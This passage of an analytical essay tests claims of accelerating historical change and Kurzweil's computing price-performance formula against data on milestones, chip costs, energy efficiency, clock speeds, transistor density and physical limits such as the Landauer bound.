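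Selective memory is unlikely to explain all of the apparent acceleration. Geologists have searched rocks from long before the Cambrian and found mostly microbes, and archaeologists don't expect to discover a city from 100,000 years ago. Some early changes did take much longer than later ones. But selective memory and real acceleration produce the same kind of line on the Countdown chart, so we can't tell from the line how much each contributes.

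If history followed one hyperbola towards 2029, forecasters in earlier centuries should have found roughly the same date from the data of their own time, and that agreement would be better evidence. Bellina and colleagues give a counterexample, which they credit to von Foerster's 1960 paper on population. A forecaster in Charlemagne's time, with data up to 800, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, in about 1100. One in Napoleon's time would have predicted it only 30 years ahead. Real acceleration would shorten the wait in this way, but the predicted date also moved by about seven centuries, and both dates passed without a singularity. The example uses population data, so the date can't have moved because people forgot important events.

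### Do independent lists settle the matter?

Korotayev answers the charge that Modis and Panov chose their milestones arbitrarily by saying that the two worked independently. Modis was in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, they used different sources, and both told him they hadn't known of each other's work. Yet their lists give end dates only two years apart.

The lists share many events, including the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion, writing, the fall of Rome and the Industrial Revolution, but differ on others.

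| | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 19,200 years ago | 9,000 to 12,000 years ago |
| Control of fire | 325,000 years ago | 600,000 to 700,000 years ago |
| Turning points from 1900 on | 1900, 1950, 1995 | 1950, 1990 |
| The latest turning point | Internet and human genome | End of the communist bloc |

The lists agree much better on how often turning points occur than on what they are or when they happened. Defenders can say that the overall acceleration must be real if it survives these differences. But the lists would also agree in spacing and differ in content if people gave roughly equal space to each stretch of logarithmic time, whichever events they chose to fill it.

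Comparing independent lists of milestones removes errors that their compilers don't share, but not a bias that comes from their common position in time. Two people standing side by side on a straight road will agree that the nearest telegraph poles look furthest apart. Adding a third observer beside them doesn't help, because checking for the bias requires someone at another point on the road.

### What a fair test would need

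Old history books and encyclopedias offer that other viewpoint. Researchers could take works written in about 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2000, extract the major events by the same rules, and fit the same type of curve to each set. If the end date moved later with the date of writing, selective memory would be the better explanation. If all four sets gave roughly the same year, the case for real convergence would be much stronger than it is now.

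The rules for choosing and dating milestones would have to be fixed before anyone saw the results. Otherwise an author could repair a failed forecast by adding or merging milestones afterwards. The rules should define what makes an event a milestone, when two events count as one, and whether to date a drawn-out change such as agriculture from its beginning or its midpoint. The people who apply them shouldn't know which theory they are testing.

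Records that officials kept at the time avoid much of the problem, because nobody has to remember which events mattered. Bellina and colleagues examined United States patents from 1800 to 2020. The number of patents grew especially fast until about 1860 and roughly exponentially after that, with no sign of reaching infinity at a finite date. Patents are an imperfect measure of progress, since changes in law and business habits affect how many people file, but they do record invention year by year.

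A forecast of the next milestone could also serve as a test if it came with a clear criterion for what counts as that milestone. Modis forecasts one for 2033 but gives no such criterion. A cluster of achievements in AI and robotics could confirm his forecast, but so could several that came ten years early, if he averaged their dates with those of later ones. He would need to name the achievements now and give the earliest and latest years in which they could occur.

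## Has computing per dollar followed the predicted curve?

Computing has kept getting cheaper since Kurzweil published his formula in 2001, but more slowly than the formula predicted. In 2023, two ordinary graphics cards delivered between a thirteenth and a two-hundredth of the predicted computing per dollar, depending on the card and the kind of arithmetic. The doubling time has also grown longer, although the formula predicted that it would shrink.

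### Kurzweil's machines and Nordhaus's

Kurzweil's series covers 49 machines. According to him, it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and by 2001 the industry was adding another million every day. Moravec (1998) plotted 150 machines in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* and found a similar pattern. His data show a thousandfold gain over hand calculation between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, so the doubling time fell from about four years to about two.

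The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices. He measured speed relative to a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He rated early machines by addition time because they could do little but add, and later computers by broader formulas and then by standard sets of test programs.

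Linking several measures in this way could introduce drift. To check for this, a colleague of Nordhaus timed an ordinary Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation. Nordhaus's index gave 410 billion, which is very close over such a range.

By his estimate, the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of that fall came after 1944, the most likely date for a break in the trend. The rates below are continuously compounded, so a decline of 69 per cent a year would halve the price every year.

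| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus can't distinguish the pre-war rate of improvement from zero. Calculating machines did help. A manufacturer reported in 1909 that a clerk with an adding machine finished nine minutes' work in a minute and a half. But progress was slow enough that at a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator, taking an average of 75 seconds to add fifty numbers compared with the operator's 120.

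The post-war rates also depart from Kurzweil's formula, in which the growth rate rises smoothly throughout. Progress slowed for three decades, for reasons Nordhaus couldn't identify, and then sped up sharply in the mid-1980s.

The two men disagree most about the years before the war. The formula implies a 6,000-fold gain per dollar between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus's trend implies a gain of about 27 per cent. His early data are weak. He found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 to have reasonably reliable prices and speeds, and estimates for the same machine could differ threefold. But a threefold error is far too small to explain the disagreement. Part of it may come from operating costs, which Nordhaus includes and which a faster machine doesn't necessarily reduce. If he is right about the pre-war years, the century contains one large break in the trend rather than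 a continuous acceleration.

### Faster than exponential, but on which curve?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the shape of the trend statistically. They used six measures covering information storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation, with and without cost. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-breaking machines, so a poor product couldn't lower the trend, and fitted the curve

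y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, α and β set the starting level and the speed, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the bracket shrinks to zero at a finite date, where performance becomes infinite. The doubling time at any moment is

(ln 2 / β) × (1 + λ(α + βt))

so it changes by λ × ln 2 every year. With an illustrative λ of −0.05, it would shrink by about 0.035 years annually, and a doubling time of three years would reach zero after 87 years.

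λ came out negative for all six measures, by more than chance would explain. This is good evidence that progress wasn't a simple exponential over the whole period. It doesn't establish Kurzweil's double exponential, because two other curves fit about equally well: the hyperbola above, and two exponentials joined at a break, as in Nordhaus's account. The double exponential came third, but Nagy and colleagues considered the differences too small to rank the three.

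These curves nearly coincide over the years with data, but afterwards only the joined exponentials keep a constant doubling time. Nagy and colleagues were wary of using the joined curve as a forecast, because a trend that can change once could change again. Machines built after their data ended can help show which curve fits best.

### The formula against real processors

The formula gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 in 2023, 5 × 10¹⁶ in 2025 and 10¹⁷ in 2026. Kurzweil's values from 2000 onwards assume neural-network calculations, which are at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones, so the low-precision arithmetic used in AI is the fairer test.

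Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven decimal digits, is better for comparing hardware across decades. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses it for that reason, but notes that newer chips often run faster in less precise formats.

The prices and speeds below come from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post that defends Kurzweil's curve, and from the discussion under it. The post's table mislabels the graphics cards' 32-bit speeds as 8-bit, and a reader supplied the RTX 4090's real 8-bit speeds. Some of the figures assume that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros.

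| Processor and price | Arithmetic | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall against the formula for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600, $270 | 32-bit | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 130-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, $1,600 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 210-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, $1,600 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, $1,600 | 8-bit, skipping zeros | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 13-fold |
| Nvidia H100, $30,600 | 8-bit, skipping zeros | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 83-fold |

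The post places the RX 7600 on Kurzweil's trend, but its writer fitted the curve by eye. The formula's value rises by 21 powers of ten from 1900 to 2023, and a hundredfold gap is easy to overlook on a chart covering that range.

Low-precision arithmetic hasn't become a hundred times cheaper than 32-bit arithmetic, as Kurzweil's discount assumes. If it had, the RX 7600 would reach 8 × 10¹⁵, close to the prediction. The RTX 4090 does about eight times as many 8-bit operations as 32-bit ones, or sixteen times if it can skip zeros. Kurzweil expected the discount particularly from analogue circuits under digital control, while these processors are digital throughout.

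Two adjustments roughly cancel. If the formula is in year-2000 dollars, a buyer in 2023 would have had about $1,770 to spend, which narrows each gap by a little under half. But manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and a connection in a neural network needs both, so counting connections doubles each gap.

32-bit performance per dollar has since fallen relative to the formula. Nvidia's RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 105 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or 5.2 × 10¹³ per $1,000. The RTX 4090's figure was the same, while the formula's prediction rose almost fivefold between 2023 and 2025. Nvidia has put more of its effort into the shorter number formats that AI customers want.

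Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and computing hardware, measures specialised AI chips by multiplying each chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. One 8-bit operation therefore counts as eight bit-operations, and a move to shorter numbers doesn't look like progress. At the end of 2025, the average $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations a second, equivalent to 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers. The formula's figure for 2025 is almost 300 times the number of 8-bit operations. Even if every bit-operation counted as a full calculation, the formula's figure would be about 36 times too high.

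Google's TPU v6e offers the best value in Epoch's data, at about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations for $1,000, but that is about 110 times less than predicted. This figure is based on the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, so an outside customer would probably get less for the money.

Kurzweil's own later figures confirm the shortfall. In his 2024 book, he reported an 11,200-fold gain since 2005, but his formula required a gain of about 220,000-fold by 2023. The book's chart of the best price-performance achieved up to 2023 has a vertical axis that ends at a trillion computations a second per dollar. That equals 10¹⁵ for $1,000, a tenth of what his formula gives for 2023.

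The error looks smaller when measured in years. The formula predicted the TPU v6e's computing per dollar for 2018, so the best AI chip of 2025 was about seven years late. On Kurzweil's curve, a tenfold gain now takes about three years, but at the actual rate since 2023 it takes almost six, so the delay keeps growing. If that rate continues, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second in about 2033 with the best-value chips, or in about 2036 with average ones.

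### The doubling time has grown longer

The formula's growth rate was nearly right for the first years after publication. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports a series in which instructions per second per dollar grew by about 77 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014, compared with the 87 per cent the formula predicted.

A former chip designer who replied to the forum post used a list on Wikipedia to work out how long each hundredfold gain in computing per dollar had taken. The table shows his figures as doubling times, alongside the formula's value for the middle of each period.

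| Period | Time for a hundredfold gain | Actual doubling time | Formula's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | 6 years | 11 months | 14 months |
| 2003–2012 | 9 years | 16 months | 13 months |
| 2012–2023 | 11 years | 20 months | 12 months |

The list contains few machines, and its compilers drew on sources of uneven quality, so the doubling times aren't precise to the month. But Epoch's more careful figures are consistent with the last row. In inflation-adjusted dollars, Nvidia's GB300, the newest of its chips in Epoch's data, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and does about 200 times as much work. Work per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, doubling about every 21 months. The formula predicted a gain of about 770-fold.

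Kurzweil might count a larger gain than Epoch does, because Epoch adjusts for precision. If the P100 works with 16-bit numbers and the GB300 with 4-bit numbers, and each operation counts equally, the gain rises to about 150-fold, which is still well short of 770-fold.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, gives the most recent estimate, that computing per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, whereas the formula predicts a doubling time of ten and a half months in 2026. The 90 per cent interval is wide, from 36 to 66 per cent a year, but even its upper end is well below the formula's rate of about 120 per cent.

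Progress over these three years was also very uneven. Price-performance rose by only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Growth in the second half of the period was close to Kurzweil's curve, but measurements from the first half alone would have suggested that the trend had ended.

Total computing capacity is growing faster than price-performance. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, spending must have grown by roughly two-thirds a year.

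### What shortages do to the curve

A price-performance curve depends on markets as well as engineering. When demand exceeds supply, sellers can charge more for the same chip, which lowers calculations per dollar. H100 buyers paid about 19 times the price of an RTX 4090 for about three times the 8-bit speed. They were also paying for more memory and faster links between chips, which calculations per dollar does not measure.

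Epoch's series ends in the last quarter of 2025, so it doesn't cover the effect of chip and memory shortages on prices in 2026. Later quarters might not show the effect either, because Epoch gives most chips a single representative price from around the time they started shipping in volume, which would miss a later rise. It also prices the processor card or module rather than the complete server, which needs additional memory. The 49 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to the gains between chip generations than to what a buyer paid in a particular month of 2026.

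### Did the sixth paradigm arrive?

Kurzweil took the brain as the model for his sixth paradigm, three-dimensional circuits. His leading example was circuitry made of carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon atoms), which already worked in laboratories. He estimated that a cubic inch of this circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. He also listed three-dimensional silicon chips and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing.

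Nanotube computers exist, but only as experiments. Teams at Stanford and MIT built one with 178 transistors in 2013 and a processor with more than 14,000 in 2019, respectively. An H100 has 80 billion silicon transistors. No molecular technology has replaced silicon in ordinary computers, although Kurzweil had expected Moore's law to end and such a technology to take over by 2019.

Parallel processors kept the trend going instead. In the 2000s, engineers found that they couldn't keep making a single processor faster without overheating it, so they used additional transistors to build many arithmetic units that work at the same time. Graphics processors already had this design, because a video game repeats similar calculations for millions of points on a screen. Neural networks also perform huge numbers of simple multiplications, so the same chips suited them. Kurzweil had stressed in 2001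 that the brain gets its power from slow parts working in parallel, and he was right that computers would benefit from the same approach.

The forum post counts graphics processors as a separate paradigm. But they belong to the fifth paradigm in Kurzweil's classification, because they are integrated circuits with a different layout. If every successful redesign counted as a new paradigm, there would always be a successor to cite.

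Stacked chips are closer to his prediction. Manufacturers now place stacks of memory chips next to AI processors and build flash memory, the kind used in phones, with hundreds of layers of storage cells. Stacking has therefore become important for memory, but most calculation still happens in a single layer of transistors.

Heat is one reason. Ten layers of busy processors produce ten times as much heat as one, but most of it must escape through the top surface, which stays the same size. A reader of the forum post made the related objection that most transistors in a tall stack would have to stay switched off most of the time.

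Cost is a more direct problem for a curve measured in dollars. When engineers halved a transistor's width and length, four times as many fitted on the same piece of silicon, often for little more money. But ten stacked processors need about ten times as much processed silicon as one, so calculations per dollar hardly change. Flash memory doesn't have this problem because manufacturers cut through many layers at once, so each extra layer is cheap. A three-dimensional processor would need a similarly cheap method to restore the old rate of improvement.

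### The falling price of an AI capability

People who use AI usually want a result, such as a translation or a working program, and don't care how many multiplications it takes. The price of such results has fallen much faster than the price of hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. It attributes this to economic forces, more efficient hardware and better algorithms.

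Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes) fell more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied between tasks.

Neither figure measures what Kurzweil's formula predicts. Leaving aside the seller's profit, the cost of a completed task is

cost per task = (dollars per operation) × (operations per token) × (tokens per task)

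Better hardware lowers only the first term. If hardware improves 1.49-fold in a year and the cost of a result falls fivefold, other causes must account for the remaining factor of about 3.4, or about 6.7 if the cost falls tenfold. If a programmer gets the same answer with a tenth of the multiplications, the answer costs much less, but $1,000 still buys the same number of calculations.

Because of the last term, tokens can get cheaper while tasks get more expensive. Suppose a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses twenty times as many tokens because it writes out a long chain of reasoning. Each task then costs twice as much. If the older model could already do the task, the user can avoid the extra cost by staying with that model or choosing a smaller one. If only the new model can do the task, there is no earlier price for comparison. *The Price of Progress* similarly reports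 that much of the recent improvement on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. A fixed level of ability can therefore become cheaper every year while the best available ability becomes more expensive.

The rapid fall in price supports Kurzweil's broad claim that information technology gets exponentially cheaper, but the record covers only a few years, compared with more than a century for hardware. Test scores can also overstate practical ability if the questions, or similar ones, appeared in a model's training data. Some causes of the fall can't repeat indefinitely. For example, a company that cuts its profit margin from 80 to 20 per cent of the price can charge a quarter as much with no technical improvement.

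## How much less energy, space and time does a computation need now, and what are the limits?

Since the 1940s, engineers have cut the energy, time and space a machine needs for a computation by enormous factors. But energy efficiency has improved more slowly since about 2000, and a single step takes almost as long now as it did in the mid-2000s. The trend also doesn't extend back through all the epochs, since a living cell uses far less energy to add one building block to a protein than a chip uses to multiply two numbers.

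### Energy: slower gains since 2000

The usual measure of energy efficiency is computations per joule, where a joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey recalls finding in 2011 that this figure had doubled every 1.6 years since the computer age began. For the years after 2000 alone, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years. Data from the chip company AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched the slower trend almost exactly.

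The energy efficiency of supercomputers improved slightly faster. Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for 2009 to 2019. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found a doubling time of 2.3 years for the best machines between 2008 and 2023 in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*. For leading AI chips, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a gain of about 40 per cent a year. It gives the equivalent doubling time as 2.7 years, but growth of 40 per cent a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years.

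| Machines | Period | Doubling time | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers | 1946–2009 | 1.6 years | 76-fold |
| All computers | 2000–2016 | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| Supercomputers | 2009–2019 | 2.1 years | 27-fold |
| Supercomputers | 2008–2023 | 2.3 years | 21-fold |
| Leading AI chips | Up to 2026 | 2.1 years | 29-fold |

Much of the newest gain comes from using fewer bits per number. Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation of AI chips, does about 3.5 times as many 4-bit operations a second as the previous generation but only about 1.6 times as many 16-bit ones, according to SemiAnalysis. If the power ratings in 3DTested's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* are right, each chip draws 1.5 times as much power. Rubin would then do more than twice as many 4-bit operations per joule, but only about 7 per cent more 16-bit ones. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits,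 so chip designers can't repeat this gain many times.

All these figures describe machines working at full speed. Koomey points out that most computers spend most of their time idle or asleep, and that efficiency in typical use improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016. This faster improvement matters for a laptop's battery, but much less for an AI data centre that keeps its chips busy.

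### Time: why clock speeds stalled

A processor works in time with a clock, and until the early 2000s engineers could speed up the clock each time they shrank the transistors. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why this didn't overheat the chip. Switching a transistor means charging or discharging it, which takes energy proportional to CV², where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, switch faster and can work at a lower voltage.

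The table shows what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's length and width to 0.7 times their old values. Each entry is a multiple of the old value.

| | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Switches per second | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
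| Power per square millimetre | 1 | 2 |

The first column shows Dennard scaling, where each generation of chips has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and gives off no more heat per square millimetre than the last. In the second column, the heat doubles with every generation.

Engineers ended up in the second column because transistors leak a little current even when switched off. Lowering the operating voltage much further would also require lowering the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on, which increases the leakage. At room temperature, each tenfold cut in leakage requires raising the threshold by at least 60 millivolts. This minimum comes from the random thermal motion of electrons, so better manufacturing of ordinary transistors can't reduce it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, report that leakage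 grew from about 0.01 per cent of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to roughly 10 per cent at a tenth of that size. A new transistor shape later cut leakage sharply, but chips still run at about 0.7 volts.

Intel's fastest desktop processors went from about 0.3 gigahertz (billion ticks a second) in 1997 to 3 in 2002. Clock speeds then levelled off at about 3 gigahertz because faster chips produced too much heat, as *A multimessenger view of galaxies and quasars from now to mid-century* (2018) notes. At the earlier pace, they would have passed 10,000 gigahertz by now. The fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 gigahertz, while Nvidia's H100 runs at only 1.83.

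The H100 makes up for its slow clock by working in parallel, completing about 540,000 16-bit operations per tick, so it finishes many independent calculations far sooner than an older chip. But a calculation of a thousand steps, each depending on the previous answer, still takes at least a thousand ticks. For machine minds to think ever faster, and not just about more things at once, the time per step would have to keep falling, but that decline has mostly stopped.

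### Space: what a "3-nanometre" chip measures

Engineers fit about 500,000 times as many transistors into the same area in 2022 as in 1971, a doubling every 2.7 years on average. The Intel 4004 of 1971 had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres, or about 190 per square millimetre. The Nvidia H100 of 2022 has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre.

Manufacturing processes are named after lengths much smaller than the transistors they produce. The names once gave the approximate size of a real feature, such as the length of a transistor's gate, the part that turns the current on and off. Manufacturers later multiplied the number in the name by about 0.7 with each generation, regardless of the actual dimensions. In a "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart, according to Ho and colleagues. On an H100 chip, the average transistor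 takes up a square about 100 nanometres across. If transistors took up squares 3 nanometres across, a chip of that size could hold 90 trillion of them, more than a thousand times the actual number.

Confusing names with sizes can distort forecasts. The 2018 astronomy paper gave the size of the technology of its day as about 14 nanometres and predicted that it would reach a limit of 2 to 3 nanometres around 2025. The names did reach that range. The distance between gates is still many times larger, so the size of atoms doesn't limit it yet, but an industry roadmap cited by Ho and colleagues forecasts that it will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Shrinking by that much in both directions would fit 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area.

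### Cells, brains and chips compared

To test whether each epoch computes with fewer resources, we need to compare operations in genes, brains and machines. In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) treat protein synthesis as a computation because it reliably turns an input, a strand of genetic instructions, into a definite output, a protein. A ribosome, a molecular machine, reads the strand and adds one of 20 kinds of amino acid at each step. Each step uses four molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, which supply about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

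For a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, they cite estimates that work out to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. The times and volumes for ribosomes and synapses below are rounded textbook values. The energy per transistor assumes that a tenth of the H100's transistors switch at each tick, which Ho and colleagues consider typical. The chip volumes include only a transistor layer 0.1 micrometres deep, and the time for a 16-bit operation assumes four ticks.

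| Operation | Energy (joules) | Time (seconds) | Volume (cubic micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome adds an amino acid | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.000004 |
| Synapse passes on a signal | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.001 | 1 |
| H100 transistor switches | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 |
| H100 does one 16-bit operation | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 150 |

Unlike energy and volume, time per operation falls at both steps, from cells to brains and from brains to chips. Energy per operation rises at least a thousandfold from the ribosome to the synapse. A transistor uses less energy than a synapse, but about 150 times as much as a ribosome. Volume also rises from the ribosome to the synapse, and it falls from the synapse to the transistor only if we ignore most of the silicon wafer's thickness. Wafers are about 0.8 millimetres thick, and counting the full thickness gives each transistor about 8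 cubic micrometres, more than a synapse.

The main objection to such a table is that these operations do different amounts of work. A ribosome can only choose among 20 amino acids, while a chip can run any program. Choosing one of 20 equally likely options settles about 4.3 bits, so the ribosome uses about 7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per bit. The H100 uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each bit of a 16-bit result, or 600,000 times as much. A defender of STEM compression could say that a synaptic signal accomplishes more than adding an amino acid, which justifies using more energy. That may be true, but showing it would require a measure of accomplishment that applies to both.

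Evolution also seems to have stopped improving this operation long ago. Kempes and colleagues find that the smallest bacteria spend over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest, because they must keep replacing damaged proteins. The largest bacteria use little more energy than the ribosome itself needs, and yeast and mammal cells are no more efficient. When Kempes and colleagues replotted power per gram against the date each kind of life appeared, the average rose and then fell, which doesn't fit a steady climb in Chaisson's energy rate density.

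Whether chips are now more energy-efficient than whole brains depends on how many operations a brain performs, and estimates of that differ widely. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, as Kurzweil estimates, each operation takes 10⁻¹⁵ joules, about 1/700 of what an H100 needs. If it performs 10¹³, as Moravec estimates, each takes 2 × 10⁻¹² joules, almost three times as much as on an H100. The two are equally efficient if the brain performs about 2.8 × 10¹³ operations a second.

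Newer chips raise that break-even point if low-precision arithmetic is good enough. Nvidia states that a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips can perform 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations a second when training AI models, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. A brain would have to perform more than about 280 trillion such operations a second to be more efficient. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is still about 70 times higher. If he is right, the step from the third epoch to the fourth has so far made computation less energy-efficient.

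### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A thought experiment explains why. A single gas molecule stores a bit in a box with a partition down the middle. The molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started.

One way is to take out the partition and slowly push the molecule into the left half with a piston. A single molecule in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work needed to halve the volume from V is

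∫ (kT / v) dv, from V/2 to V = kT ln 2

The molecule has the same thermal energy at the end as at the start, so all this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

No method can do better on average, because erasure turns two possible states of the box into one, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must become more disordered to compensate. Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because a refrigerator uses at least as much energy to pump the heat out as the cooling saves.

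The gap between chips and this limit depends on how many bits an operation has to erase. Ho and colleagues estimate that a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. If a tenth of them switch and each switch erases one bit, the minimum energy for a multiplication is 480 times the Landauer limit.

| What the H100 does | Energy used (joules) | Minimum (joules) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
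| Switches one transistor, erasing one bit | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 17,000 |
| One 16-bit operation, erasing 480 bits | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 500,000 |
| One 16-bit operation, erasing one bit | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 250 million |

The second ratio is larger than the first because the H100 switches about 15,000 transistors for each operation, not 480. Many of them move data or control other transistors. A ribosome comes much closer to its minimum energy, which Kempes and colleagues calculate as kT ln 20 for choosing one of 20 amino acids. It uses 26 times that much. Copying DNA takes about 165 times its minimum.

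### How much further can silicon go?

In 1985, the physicist Richard Feynman saw room for a 100-billion-fold reduction in the electricity used per computation. Koomey noted in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* that engineers had since achieved less than a 100,000-fold reduction, which left room for at least another millionfold reduction. Ho and colleagues expect a far smaller reduction from conventional silicon.

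The estimate adds the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Reliable switching needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit, since a weaker signal would get lost in thermal noise. Charging the wires probably accounts for most of the energy used in today's chips, and the capacitance of a centimetre of wire barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Shorter wires and lower voltages would reduce the energy needed, but below about 0.1 to 0.2 volts, leakage and errors would cancel the savings. The final sum omits leakage because it should stay small at sensible voltages.

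Since none of these quantities is known precisely, Ho and colleagues drew many random values for each from a plausible range. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, chips would be 200 times as efficient as the H100 by around 2038, about 16 years after its release.

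To make this comparison, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Nvidia's figures for Rubin suggest a ratio of only about 9. If we count actual 4-bit operations and include the power for the rest of the data centre, Rubin's energy efficiency is about 340 times below the estimated limit.

The energy limit also restricts how cheap computation can become. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs about $30,000 to buy and $3,000 to run for five years, so electricity is still a small part of the total. But even if chips became almost free, a calculation would still cost as much as the electricity it used. Kurzweil's price formula gives 4 × 10²⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2050, which would require about 85 gigawatts at the estimated silicon limit. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, at the Landauer limit, this $1,000 computer would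 draw more than a megawatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, nine hours of electricity would cost more than the computer.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that Landauer disproved John von Neumann's suspicion that every logical step must dissipate this minimum energy. AND, for example, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the step loses information. NOT swaps 0 and 1, so we can always recover the input, and in principle the step doesn't have to dissipate any energy.

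Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation with reversible steps. One building block is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits alone and flips the third if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores all three. A reversible computer can compute an answer, copy it to blank memory and then run backwards to clear its intermediate results without erasing anything.

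The computer also has to move its electric charge gently. An ordinary chip connects a wire to the full voltage at once and loses ½CV² as heat. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the loss is about

(RC / t) × CV²

where R is the circuit's resistance and RC is its natural response time. Taking 100 times the response time cuts the loss to about a fiftieth of the usual amount. This saves energy at the expense of time, and the extra gates and stored notes take up space. Reversible computing could therefore break the Landauer limit for ordinary logic without reducing every resource at once.

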